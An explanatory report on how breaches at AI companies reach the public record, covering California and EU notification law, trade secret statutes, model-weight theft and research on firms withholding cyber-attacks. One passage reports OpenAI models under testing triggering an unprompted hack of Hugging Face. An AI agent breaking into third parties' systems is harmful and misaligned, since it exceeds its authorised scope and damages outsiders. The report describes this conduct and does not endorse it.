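# Which AI Company Breaches Become Public: Disclosure Rules and Incentives

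## What can be stolen from an AI company, and who might be told

A breach at an AI company is any event in which someone accesses the company's systems or information without authority, or in which that information is left exposed. Some breaches become public within days, others after a year or more, and an unknown number never do. Whether and when the public learns of a breach depends largely on what information got out. If customers' email addresses and passwords leak together, a company that does business in California has 30 days to tell the affected Californians, and under European Union law it generally has 72 hours to tell a regulator. If someone copies the designs of the company's next model without accessing any personal data, the company may not have to tell anyone.

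The laws that require notice mostly protect people whose personal data a company keeps. The things an AI company would least like to lose are not personal data, so whether it must disclose a theft has little to do with how serious the loss is.

### What there is to take

Like any online business, an AI company holds user data such as names, email addresses, passwords and billing records. It also holds what people type into its chatbots, which can be much more private than a billing address.

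Source code means the programs the company uses to train and run its models. Research secrets are the techniques and know-how that make those models better or cheaper than a rival's. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, gives a rough idea of their value by reporting that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of these secrets take up tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even a transformative one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Much of this material would legally count as a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps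 to protect.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. An earlier RAND study (2024) on protecting weights cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which defines how the numbers fit together, but the weights may reveal the architecture. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes weights as the end product of a developer's whole investment and warns that a capable adversary who stole them might wipe out years of technological lead.

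Whether weights or research secrets are more valuable depends on the thief. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they are a single model that will become outdated. A stolen technique, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. For disclosure, it matters more that weights are one very large file that a company can keep in a few guarded places, while research secrets are spread across documents, chat channels and many people's memories.

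### How it gets out

Most people picture a breach as an intrusion, in which an outsider enters the company's own systems. Insider theft is when an employee or contractor takes something their job already gave them access to. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that AI developers are exposed to insider theft because gathering data and training a large model takes many teams, and many people end up with access to the weights.

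A supplier breach exposes a company's information through another firm that stores or handles it, and such breaches can occur in chains. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that attackers went through a cloud provider to reach development machines at Fireworks, which supplies AI systems to other businesses. Greig also reports that Notion, which makes workplace software, then issued a notice about its own customers.

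Accidental exposure starts with a mistake rather than a theft, such as when someone leaves a database open to the internet or a researcher reveals too much in a conference talk.

In an agent-caused breach, an AI company's own agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, break into a third party's systems without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had triggered a hack of the AI startup Hugging Face, according to CNA's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026).

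Nobody outside the companies can tell how common each of these is. For research secrets, the nearest thing to an estimate comes from the 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted. They rated spying through people, and weaknesses in the company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible routes for attackers of every skill level. These ratings are informed opinions about what could happen, and don't show how often it has. If they are right, much of the danger lies in events that look nothing like hacking and leave few of its traces.

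### Who might be told

Four audiences have some interest in hearing of a breach, and they want different things from the news.

Affected people need to know about a breach soon enough to protect themselves. California, for example, requires breach notices to include the heading "What You Can Do". If the breached company sells to other businesses, those businesses may then have people of their own to warn.

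Authorities such as data-protection regulators, attorneys general and the police want enough detail to investigate and to check that the company met its obligations. They may receive a confidential report.

A company with shares on a US stock exchange must use Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K to report any material cybersecurity incident, meaning one likely to matter to a reasonable investor. Investors in a private company rely on the company to tell them about an incident.

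The general public finds out last, usually from a customer who passes on a letter or a journalist who reads a filing.

When user data is stolen, the affected people are easy to find because their names are in the stolen file. The people affected by a theft of model weights would include anyone the thief later harmed with the model, and no company could identify them in advance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would bring risks like those of openly released models, potentially without any of the mitigations. The general public therefore has the most at stake when weights are stolen, but notice laws serve it least directly.

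### Four settings of a disclosure rule

Four choices define any disclosure rule: what triggers the duty to report, how long the company has, who receives the report, and whether anyone publishes it. Two laws that differ widely in these choices are section 1798.82 of the California Civil Code, which CounselStack reproduces in its current form, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Article 33 of the GDPR covers reports to regulators, and *Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* covers notice to individuals.

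| Duty | Trigger | Time allowed | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, notice to residents | An unauthorised person acquires certain kinds of personal information, either unencrypted or with the key | 30 calendar days from discovery | The residents concerned | Not normally; in very large breaches a web posting and notice to statewide media, plus email where possible, may replace individual notices |
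| California, copy to the state | The company must notify more than 500 residents of a single breach | 15 calendar days after notifying them | Attorney general | Yes, on the attorney general's website |
| GDPR, Article 33 | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | Data-protection regulator | No provision |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach of personal data likely to bring a high risk to people | Without undue delay | The people concerned | Not normally |

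The trigger matters most, because the other three settings have no effect until a breach meets it. Small differences in its wording matter too. An email address alone is personal data in Europe, but in California it counts only when combined with a password, or a security question and answer, that would open an online account. Neither trigger mentions source code, research or model weights, so a theft of only those things triggers neither law, though a thief who also took the staff directory might trigger one or both.

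Notification deadlines allow more time than they appear to. California's 30-day limit took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement* (2025), but a company may take longer if police need the delay or if it is still working out the scope of the breach. If a supplier is breached, it must alert the owner of the data immediately, but the owner's 30 days start only when that alert arrives. In Europe, a company that misses the 72-hour deadline must give reasons, and it may send its information in instalments. The European Commission wants to extend the deadline to 96 hours and focus on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. By late October 2026, member states had agreed only on their negotiating position, according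 to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the proposal was not yet law.

All these deadlines run from when the company discovers the breach, not from when it happens. The California Attorney General publishes a list of sample breach notices that gives the dates of each breach and report. Among the entries from August and September 2025, before the 30-day limit took effect, one organisation reported a breach a day after it happened, while an Orange County office reported one from January 2023, more than two and a half years earlier. The disclosure lag is the time until the report, measured from either the breach or the company's discovery of it. The list doesn't give discovery dates, so a reader cannot tell whether the county office was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it. The dates also aren't fully reliable, since one entry dates the breach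 nearly three months after its report.

People most easily overlook whether a disclosure rule requires publication. A company can meet every duty it has under Article 33 without the breach becoming public. California's threshold has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If a breach affects 400 residents, they are notified, but the breach doesn't appear on the state's list.

### From breach to public record

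The public incident record is everything outsiders can learn about past breaches from filings, notices, court cases, company posts and the press. A breach can fail to reach that record at several points.

Someone must detect a theft before anyone can disclose it, and theft of information is hard to notice because the owner still has the original. RAND put the weights of the leading models of 2024 at terabytes in size, which makes unauthorised copying easier to spot, but a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise. Theft of research secrets is even harder to detect, because people can pass them on in unrecorded conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some techniques are virtually invisible from outside the organisation that uses them, so the owner may learn nothing from studying a rival's product afterwards.

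When a company knows of a breach, the law may require it to give notice. If no law applies, the company decides for itself. A legal duty does not guarantee publicity, for the reasons above. Article 33 requires companies to document every breach of personal data, including those too minor to report, so that the regulator can check their compliance. Their private files should therefore contain a fuller record than the public one. A breach that a company knows of but does not make public is a withheld breach, such as OpenAI's 2023 breach, which the press uncovered the following year.

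Outsiders may also make a breach public. A customer may talk about a notification letter, a criminal may offer the files for sale, or a former employee may speak to a journalist. When an AI company's agent causes a breach, the victim is an outsider with a strong reason to disclose it. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI named its own models as the cause. Outsiders can even reveal a breach that the company never noticed, which no notification law can do.

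As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is weak evidence that no weights had been stolen, because the record would look the same if a company had missed a theft or had noticed one and kept quiet. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had irreversibly leaked, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. Meta's model appeared online, where anyone could see that it had leaked, but the public would have had nothing to find if a thief had kept the copy private.

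## Breach-notification laws since 2003, and why they leave out trade secrets and model weights

In April 2002, a hacker broke into the computers that ran California's state payroll, which held the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 260,000 employees. According to InformationWeek, the employees reportedly did not learn of it for two months. The law firm Littler says the data also covered state legislators, and that the breach went unreported for several weeks after it was detected. Legislators passed Senate Bill 1386 that year, and when it took effect on 1 July 2003, California became the first US state to require businesses and public agencies to tell people when someone had taken their personal data.

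The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) was meant to limit identity theft. Its opening findings describe criminals who used stolen Social Security numbers to open credit card accounts, write bad cheques and buy cars. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had received 1,932 identity theft cases in 2000, up 108% in a year. Victims had to act quickly to limit the damage, so they needed prompt notice that someone might misuse their details. The findings do not mention stolen business information. Opponents also argued about identity theft. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, objected in *California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002* (2002) that the bill would neither reduce nor prevent it.

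Almost all states have since passed similar laws, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025), an analysis of the latest amendment. Some stayed very close to the original. The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Protect Maine Citizens from Identity Theft* states its purpose in its title, and a bill before the Rhode Island General Assembly reused California's wording but covered only breaches posing "a significant risk of identity theft". The Michigan Legislature's *Identity Theft Protection Act*, a package of bills from the 2025–26 session, would still define a security breach by the unauthorised acquisition of data that compromises personal information.

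Legislators have widened these laws mostly by adding kinds of personal data. California's original list covered Social Security numbers, driver's licence or state identity card numbers, and financial account numbers together with the code that gives access to the account. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 46* (2013) added logins for online accounts. California then added biometric data in 2019 and genetic data in 2021. Oklahoma's 2008 law did not change until January 2026, when an amendment took effect that also broadened the types of personal information covered, according to Mondaq's *2026 data breach law updates California and Oklahoma*.

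### California's test, step by step

GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces the current text of section 1798.82, which applies to anyone who does business in California and owns or licenses computerised data that includes personal information. After a breach, a company has to establish what kind of data was involved, what happened to it, and whether encryption protected it.

Data can qualify in two ways. The first is a person's name (a first name or initial with a last name) combined with at least one of these:

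- a Social Security number
- a driver's licence, passport, tax or similar government identification number
- a financial account or card number, with any code or password needed to open the account
- medical information
- health insurance information
- biometric data used to authenticate someone, such as a fingerprint
- data from automated licence plate readers
- genetic data

The second is a username or email address together with a password or security question and answer that would open an online account. This combination counts even without the person's name.

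Anything else falls outside the definition, however private. Chatbot conversations, for instance, aren't on the list. A conversation in which a named user describes an illness might count as medical information, which the statute defines broadly, but one about the same user's marriage would not.

The statute requires notice after an "unauthorized acquisition", which means that someone without authority obtained the data, or that the company reasonably believes they did. If an intruder could have opened a customer file but the logs give no reason to think they did, the company doesn't have to notify anyone. Employees who obtain data in good faith for their work don't cause a breach unless they misuse the data or disclose it without authority, so insider theft counts. The duty to notify doesn't depend on whether anyone is likely to suffer harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California*, a law firm's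 summary of the state's rules, lists no risk-of-harm threshold, whereas the Rhode Island bill has one.

A company doesn't have to give notice if the data was encrypted, unless the intruder probably also has the key and the company reasonably believes the key would make the data readable.

A company whose breach meets all these tests must send each affected Californian a letter or electronic message titled "Notice of Data Breach". The notice must list the types of personal information involved and, if the company can determine them, give the date of the breach and a general description of it. The statute doesn't require the company to mention anything else the intruder took.

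Before the 30-day limit took effect in January 2026, companies had to give notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", a phrase from the 2002 bill that gave them a lot of discretion over timing. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1035* (2019) gives the example of Google, which learned in March 2018 of a breach affecting half a million accounts and disclosed it that October. The bill the committee was considering would have set a 45-day limit. The 2025 amendment set the limit at 30 days, but police needs or an unfinished investigation can still delay notice well beyond that.

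Companies have had to send the attorney general a copy of the notice after larger breaches since 2012, but they had no deadline until the 2025 amendment, as Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* explains. An early draft of the amendment gave them 15 days from discovery. Industry groups objected that 15 days is often too short to establish the basic facts or to know whether a breach passes the threshold of 500 people. In the final law, the 15 days start when the company notifies consumers, so the attorney general may learn of a breach after consumers do. The attorney general's office recorded more than 2,200 breaches between the start of 2021 and early 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

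### The European test

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, rather than listing types of data, so it covers a signed comment as well as a passport number. Its definition of a breach is also broader. Thomas Helbing's guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* quotes it as any breach of security leading to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. An intruder who only reads or deletes a file of personal data has therefore caused a breach under the GDPR.

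The GDPR also limits its notification duties according to the risk to the people concerned, which the company has to assess itself. Even when the risk is high, Article 34 doesn't require the company to notify those people if encryption or a similar measure made the data unintelligible to the intruder. Because the threshold for telling individuals is higher than the threshold for telling the regulator, the regulator knows about some breaches that the affected people may not know about.

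The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR so that companies would report a breach to the regulator only when it is likely to bring a high risk, according to LexBlog (2025). Regulators would then generally hear only of breaches serious enough that the affected people must also be told, and the less serious ones would stay in company files. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but member states rejected that in October 2026, White reports. None of these amendments would extend the GDPR's notice duties to trade secrets or model weights.

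### Why weights and research fall outside

California's notification law does not cover a theft of model weights, because the file contains no names, identity numbers or passwords. This is true regardless of how valuable the weights are, who took them or whether they were encrypted. The law does not cover source code or descriptions of training methods for the same reason. *A new day has dawned* (Gold, 2026), a lawyer's analysis of security incidents that involve AI, reaches the same conclusion about notification laws generally. Someone who extracts a model's weights has not accessed anyone's Social Security number or financial account, although the harm to the company may be substantial.

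Internal research discussions usually have names on them. That doesn't trigger California's law, which covers a name only when it appears with another type of data on the law's list. In Europe, an engineer's name on a post is personal data, so if the GDPR covers that engineer, an intruder who copies the discussion has technically caused a personal data breach. But whether the company must report it depends on the risk to the engineer, not on the company's loss or the danger to people whom someone might later harm with a model built from the stolen ideas. If the posts contain only technical opinions, the company can reasonably conclude that the engineer faces little risk and record the breach internally without reporting it.

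It is harder to say whether European law covers stolen weights, because models sometimes memorise passages of their training data. If a thief could extract a person's details from them, a regulator might decide that the weights contain personal data. Gold raises a similar doubt about whether deliberately corrupting a model that processes personal data counts as a breach of that data. Companies that notify too readily can cause public alarm and face lawsuits, while those that stay quiet can face penalties if the incident comes out later.

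Adding weights to the lists would not cover every way of copying a model. Gold describes attackers who send a model thousands of queries and use the answers to build an approximation of it. Each query may look like ordinary use, and the attackers never enter the company's systems, so there may be no "unauthorized acquisition" to report.

### What trade secret law offers

Two US federal statutes protect trade secrets. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing them a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court. Their shared definition covers business, scientific, technical and engineering information in almost any form. Training methods and research notes can easily meet that definition, while Gold says only that weights "may" qualify.

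Under the criminal statute, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, and stealing one for the commercial benefit of anyone other than its owner carries up to 10. Under the 2016 act, the owner can sue for damages and ask a judge to forbid the thief to use the secret. Damages can reach three times the loss if the theft was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order property seized before the accused knows of the case. The owner must sue within three years of when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it.

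Neither statute requires the owner to report a theft to anyone. Trade secret law treats the company as the victim and lets it decide whether to call the FBI or sue. Breach-notification law instead treats a company as the keeper of other people's information, so it has to tell those people when it loses that information. Reporting duties written specifically for large AI developers came only later.

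These statutes therefore add to the public record only when someone brings a case. That usually requires a suspect, and a company has little reason to sue if the intruder left no clue to their identity. Courts must also protect the secret during the case, so parts of the file may remain sealed. If the thief has only an approximation of the model, the owner must also prove that the copy derives substantially from the original. Gold points out that courts have little experience with such claims.

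### One forum, copied twice

Suppose an AI company runs an internal web forum where its researchers discuss the design of future models. On 1 March, the company discovers that an intruder has copied the entire forum.

In the first version, the forum contains only design discussions, signed with the researchers' names. California's law requires nothing, because the names aren't stored with any of the data it lists. If some of the researchers work in Europe, the company should record the breach under the GDPR, but it probably doesn't have to report it. The company can choose to sue or go to the police. No law described so far would make the theft public, even if the discussions contained the company's best ideas.

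In the second version, the intruder copies the same discussions, but an engineer had pasted a customer-support log into one thread. The log contains the names, email addresses and working passwords of 600 customers in California and 300 in the EU. The company should report the breach to the European regulator by 4 March, since it could hardly argue that stolen working passwords pose no likely risk. It will probably have to tell the European customers too, because people reuse passwords and a thief could try them on other sites. It must notify the Californians by 31 March, unless one of the grounds for delay applies. If it notifies them on that day, it must send the attorney general a copy of the notice by 15 April, and anyone can then read the copy on the state's website.

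| Duty | Design discussions only | With the customers' logins |
|---|---|---|
| California, notice to residents | None | By 31 March, unless police or the investigation need longer |
| California, copy to the attorney general | None | Within 15 days of notifying residents |
| GDPR, report to the regulator | Unlikely; a record in the company's files | By 4 March, where feasible |
| GDPR, notice to individuals | Very unlikely | Probably, without undue delay |
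| US trade secret statutes | None; the company may sue or go to the police | None; the company may sue or go to the police |
| Customer contracts | Usually none | Usually notice to the customers whose data got out |

California would not require notice if the company had encrypted the passwords in the log and the intruder didn't have the key. The 2003 version of the law would not have required notice even for unencrypted passwords, because it covered a password only if it opened a financial account.

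The same research is lost in both versions. The second becomes public because of a careless paste, but even then the public may not learn about the research. The Californian notice has to list names, email addresses and passwords as the information involved, and it could describe the incident in one sentence as unauthorised access to an internal forum. If the breach involves only online logins, the company may instead send customers an electronic message telling them to change their passwords for that account and any other where they use the same ones. Someone who read that notice on the attorney general's website would think the incident was a minor password leak.

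### Notice by contract

Companies can promise each other more than the law requires, including notice of a theft that involves no personal data. But a contract between an AI company and a business customer usually promises notice only if the customer's own data gets out, such as its files, prompts or users' accounts. This is partly because the clauses grew out of privacy law. California requires a business that passes personal information to an outside firm to have a contract that obliges the firm to protect it. In Europe, Article 33 of the GDPR, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires a firm that handles personal data for another company to tell that company about a breach without undue delay. A customer with such a contract would hear nothing in the first version of the forum example, even if the stolen designs were for the next model it planned to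 buy.

AI companies are also customers, mainly of cloud providers. If someone copies a model's weights from a provider's servers, California's rule that a supplier must alert the owner immediately doesn't apply, because it covers only personal information. The AI company then depends on its contract to require notice. A clause covering all customer data would probably include the weights, but one limited to personal data would not. Gold warns that many companies' supplier agreements may be a poor fit because lawyers drafted them for conventional breaches, and advises adding duties to cooperate after an incident that affects shared AI systems.

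A contractual notice goes to the other party, often under a confidentiality clause, and is not published. It can still lead to public notices if the recipient has duties to its own users, as happened when Notion warned its customers after the breach at Fireworks. But if a cloud provider tells an AI company that someone has copied the AI company's weights, breach-notification laws don't require the AI company to tell anyone else.

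## What companies do when the law lets them stay silent

On 12 January 2010, Google announced in a blog post, *A new approach to China*, that hackers operating from China had broken into its corporate systems and stolen intellectual property. Google had detected the attack about four weeks earlier and had since found that the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies.

The security firm McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora, and later counts put the number of targets above 34. Adobe announced on the same day as Google that it was investigating an attack. Juniper Networks and Rackspace followed within a week, and Akamai has also confirmed that the hackers targeted it. News reports named several others, including Yahoo, Northrop Grumman and Dow Chemical. Morgan Stanley's name came out in emails leaked from HBGary, a security company that had studied the attacks.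 Only five companies, including Google, appear to have confirmed publicly that they were targets, which is about a quarter of the total by Google's count and a seventh by the higher one.

According to McAfee, the hackers mainly wanted source code. Dmitri Alperovitch, who ran the firm's threat research, said companies had left their code unprotected, although it was often worth far more than the personal data they worked hard to protect. Breach-notification laws did not require a victim that had lost only source code to notify anyone.

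Unlike the other victims, Google had a decision to announce that it could hardly have explained without mentioning the attack. It had also found that outsiders were reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists connected with China. In a March update, Google (2010) explained that the attacks and the surveillance, together with growing limits on free speech in China, had led it to stop censoring its search results there.

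### Disclosed and withheld attacks compared

The most detailed evidence on how companies make this choice comes from listed companies in the years after Aurora. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) identified who had disclosed each of 276 attacks on 156 US companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider exposed it after the company had known about it for at least two days. In a third group of cases, after the news came out, the company maintained that the attack was immaterial.

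| | Company disclosed | Company withheld, outsider exposed | Company called it immaterial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 | 86 |
| Share price after three trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% | +0.27% |
| Share price after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% | +0.95% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 | 3.08 |
| Companies in high-tech industries | 22% | 9% | 26% |

The price changes are relative to the whole stock market. Only the falls after an exposure are statistically distinguishable from zero. When companies announced attacks themselves, investors barely reacted on average.

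Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose mild attacks and hide severe ones. Withheld attacks scored higher on their severity index, which reflects the type and amount of data stolen and where the breach came from, but the difference was small and only weakly significant. The gap was wider in the companies' own estimates of their losses, which averaged 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones. Those averages come from only 13 and 19 cases, respectively, too few to rule out chance.

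Managers' own stock and options seem to have influenced whether they disclosed attacks. At companies whose top executives held more stock and options than the median, managers withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at the others. In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade on news of a hidden attack when disclosure was largely up to them, and were less likely to when state law clearly required them to report it.

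Legal duties also seem to have led companies to withhold fewer attacks. Companies incorporated in states that require notice to the attorney general withheld 12% of attacks, compared with 19% for companies incorporated elsewhere. The comparison is crude because a notification law such as California's protects the state's residents wherever the company is incorporated.

Some of this silence was unlawful. Listed companies already had to disclose attacks that did material damage, and many of the breaches involved personal data. But managers had to judge what was material, which in practice let them choose whether to disclose. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the three researchers' summary of the research, says that companies usually justify silence by calling an attack immaterial, but that the true reason is probably fear of lawsuits, which follow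 disclosure almost automatically.

High-tech companies made up a larger share of the companies that disclosed breaches than of those that withheld them, even though they are sued more often than most and so have more reason to fear that disclosure will bring lawsuits. One explanation is that companies can also be sued when someone else exposes a breach, so a company with many potential plaintiffs may not want to add concealment to their complaints. The researchers suggest another explanation, that technology companies are better at finding and fixing breaches quickly.

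A later study, Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, supports the finding that investors react mildly to disclosure. It examined the first hack each company disclosed and found that share prices dropped only briefly. The attacks affected company policies for up to five years, so some of the cost may come too late to show in the share price in the month of disclosure.

### When silence pays

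A company that has discovered a breach and has no duty to report it can compare two costs. Disclosing has a cost that it will certainly pay. Staying silent costs nothing unless someone exposes the breach, in which case it costs more. If executives care only about the company's money, they will stay silent when

chance of exposure × cost of exposure < cost of disclosing

or, put another way, when the chance of exposure is below the cost of disclosing divided by the cost of exposure. With the 30-day share-price falls as the two costs, rounded to 0.7% and 3.6%, the threshold is 0.7 / 3.6, or about 19%.

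Suppose disclosing a breach would cost the shareholders of a $100 billion company $700 million, while having it exposed after staying silent would cost them $3.6 billion. If the chance of exposure is 10%, silence costs $360 million on average, so the company keeps quiet. At 30%, silence costs $1.08 billion on average, so disclosing is cheaper.

Amir and colleagues use the same data to calculate a different threshold, estimating that investors must already see a 40% chance of a hidden attack before managers will disclose one. In their model, outsiders never discover the attack, but investors mark down the shares of any silent company in case it is hiding one. Managers disclose once that markdown would be as large as the loss from disclosing. The model also assumes that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would admit to. That largest loss is then twice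 the average, or 1.44%, which they divide by 3.56% to get 40%. Without the assumption of an even spread, they estimate that the threshold is at least 20%.

The actual chance of exposure is harder to estimate. Amir and colleagues compared the breaches in their data with the totals in annual reports by the telecoms company Verizon, which compiled cases from more than 70 security firms and other organisations, mostly without naming the victims. In the information industry, about 38% of the breaches were publicly known, roughly eight times the average rate, which implies an average of about 5%. A company would clearly gain from staying silent if its chance of exposure were 5%, but not if it were 38%. These figures include breaches that companies announced themselves, so the chance that outsiders would expose a company trying to hide a breach must be lower.

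The 19% threshold is fragile, mainly because the 3.6% cost of exposure comes from only 47 breaches that companies tried and failed to hide. Nobody can measure the breaches that stayed hidden. If severe breaches are more likely to come out, 3.6% overstates what exposure would cost a typical company, and the true threshold is higher. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber Attacks?*, an earlier version of the study by Amir and Levi, put the fall for withheld attacks at about 2.6%, which would raise the threshold to 27%.

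The calculation also takes its two costs from different breaches. An executive deciding whether to disclose a serious theft needs to compare what that theft would cost if announced and if exposed, but the 0.7% comes mostly from milder attacks. Amir and colleagues estimate that an attack of the highest severity would lower the share price within three days by 1.7% if the company disclosed it and by 3.4% if the company withheld it and it was later exposed. On those figures, a company would expect to lose less by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure was below about 50%, so companies would have the most reason to hide the worst breaches.

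The 0.7% fall was also too small to distinguish from chance, so the true figure might be zero. In that case disclosing would cost nothing, and staying silent would not be worth even a small risk of exposure. The formula is therefore better for showing which factors matter to the decision than for predicting what a particular company will do.

### Findings that nobody writes down

A company can also lower its chance of exposure by keeping fewer written records of a breach. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents, and a written account of how intruders got in is among the most damaging a breached company can have.

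Two rules let companies withhold some of this material. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with a consultant the lawyer hires to help give it. Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Breached companies therefore often have an outside law firm hire the investigators, so that the findings pass through a lawyer.

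Legal privilege is an unreliable way to keep a breach investigation secret, because the investigation also serves ordinary business purposes such as fixing the network. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods describe in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* how the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold its security audits from the people suing it over a 2015 breach. The court refused to allow this, because the audits were routine work that Premera would have done anyway. Capital One took more precautions after a 2019 breach that exposed the data of 100 million customers. It hired lawyers the day after discovering the breach, and as Schwarcz and colleagues recount, the security firm Mandiant investigated under their direction and wrote a detailed final report. In 2020 a court ordered Capital One to hand the report over.

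Lawyers often discourage written reports on breaches, because a report that was never written can't be used in court. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. None of the 23 lawyers they interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to discourage reports. Some interviewees called the busiest of these practices "breach mills" because they could handle thousands of incidents a year by following the same procedure each time.

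The technology news site The Stack highlighted some of the study's footnotes. One lawyer said that findings are sometimes so bad that nobody wants to put them in writing. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to describe a particular server as vulnerable.

Lawyers also often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and limit who inside the company sees the conclusions. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, they frequently refuse to give insurers, regulators or the police any written material about the breach. A regulator may therefore know that a breach happened but be unable to learn much about it, and the company's own engineers may never get a full account of what went wrong.

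The study acknowledges that interviews can't establish how common these practices are. The habits it describes also grew out of breaches of personal data, where lawsuits were likely and expensive. If someone copies an AI company's research, there may be no group of customers with grounds to sue, so the company has less need to protect itself against lawsuits. But lawyers carried the same habits over to ransomware attacks, which also led to fewer lawsuits, and they may well do the same with stolen research. If they do, a journalist or court that asks about the theft years later may find only people's memories of it.

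### Reasons for silence at an AI company

The period Amir and colleagues studied ended in December 2015, the month OpenAI was founded, so their data can't show how today's AI developers behave. But these companies have some reasons to stay silent that a retailer would not have, because of how they raise money and compete.

A private company has no daily share price that news of a breach could lower. Investors set its value when they negotiate a funding round, perhaps once or twice a year. Announcing a breach during negotiations could lower the price of the shares on offer, while announcing it between rounds may do little damage, so the company has a reason to delay. But US securities fraud law also covers sales of private shares, so the company can't legally deceive the investors. It might therefore tell them in confidence and tell nobody else.

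Business customers give AI companies their source code, contracts and internal documents. If a company announced that an intruder had taken only research, those customers would still wonder what else the intruder had reached, and some could easily switch to a competing model. OpenAI reportedly kept its 2023 breach quiet partly because the intruder had taken no customer data, and a company in that position can tell itself that outsiders don't need to know.

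Describing the theft of a research secret can also give away part of the secret. If a company announces that someone stole a method for training models with half the computing power, its competitors learn that such a method exists and is worth looking for. This is a good reason to omit the details but a weak reason to say nothing, since the company could announce only that an intruder had copied unpublished research. A fuller account could also hurt the company if it later sued the thief. If the account described poor security, the thief's lawyers could use it to argue that the company had not properly protected the secret.

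Fear of regulation is harder to assess as a motive for silence. Proof that someone had stolen a leading model's weights would strengthen the case for mandatory security standards, and the company that disclosed the theft would share the blame for whatever rules followed. But some companies want governments to act, for example against foreign hackers, and disclosing a theft helps them argue for that. Google used its own breach that way in 2010, when it tied the attack to a dispute with the Chinese government over censorship.

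An approaching funding round or nervous customers make it more damaging to disclose a breach now, but they also make exposure more damaging, because investors and customers who learn of a breach from a newspaper will wonder what else the company has hidden. An AI company therefore won't necessarily have a higher threshold for disclosure than a retailer.

### Reasons to speak

A breach may become public even if the company stays silent. Customers and credit card companies revealed the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, which involved 40 million cards, about three weeks after it began. LinkedIn acknowledged a theft of 6.5 million encrypted passwords only after the hackers had posted them online to get other hackers' help cracking them.

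Amir and colleagues found that share prices fell 4.8% on average when an outsider exposed an attack more than two weeks after the company had learned of it, and 1.3% when the exposure came sooner. But when companies waited at least two weeks and then announced the attack themselves, their shares did no worse than those of companies that had announced promptly. This may encourage executives to wait until the news is about to come out. They would usually get warning from a journalist, who will ask for comment before publishing, but not from a thief who posts the files.

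The chance that news of a breach at an AI company will leak depends a great deal on who the thief is. Criminals who want a ransom or a buyer have to tell someone what they have. An intelligence service can use stolen model weights in private, so the most likely source of a leak is then the company's own staff. Many employees may know about the breach, and some will later join competitors or fall out with their managers. If one of them talks to a reporter, the story will cover the concealment as well as the theft.

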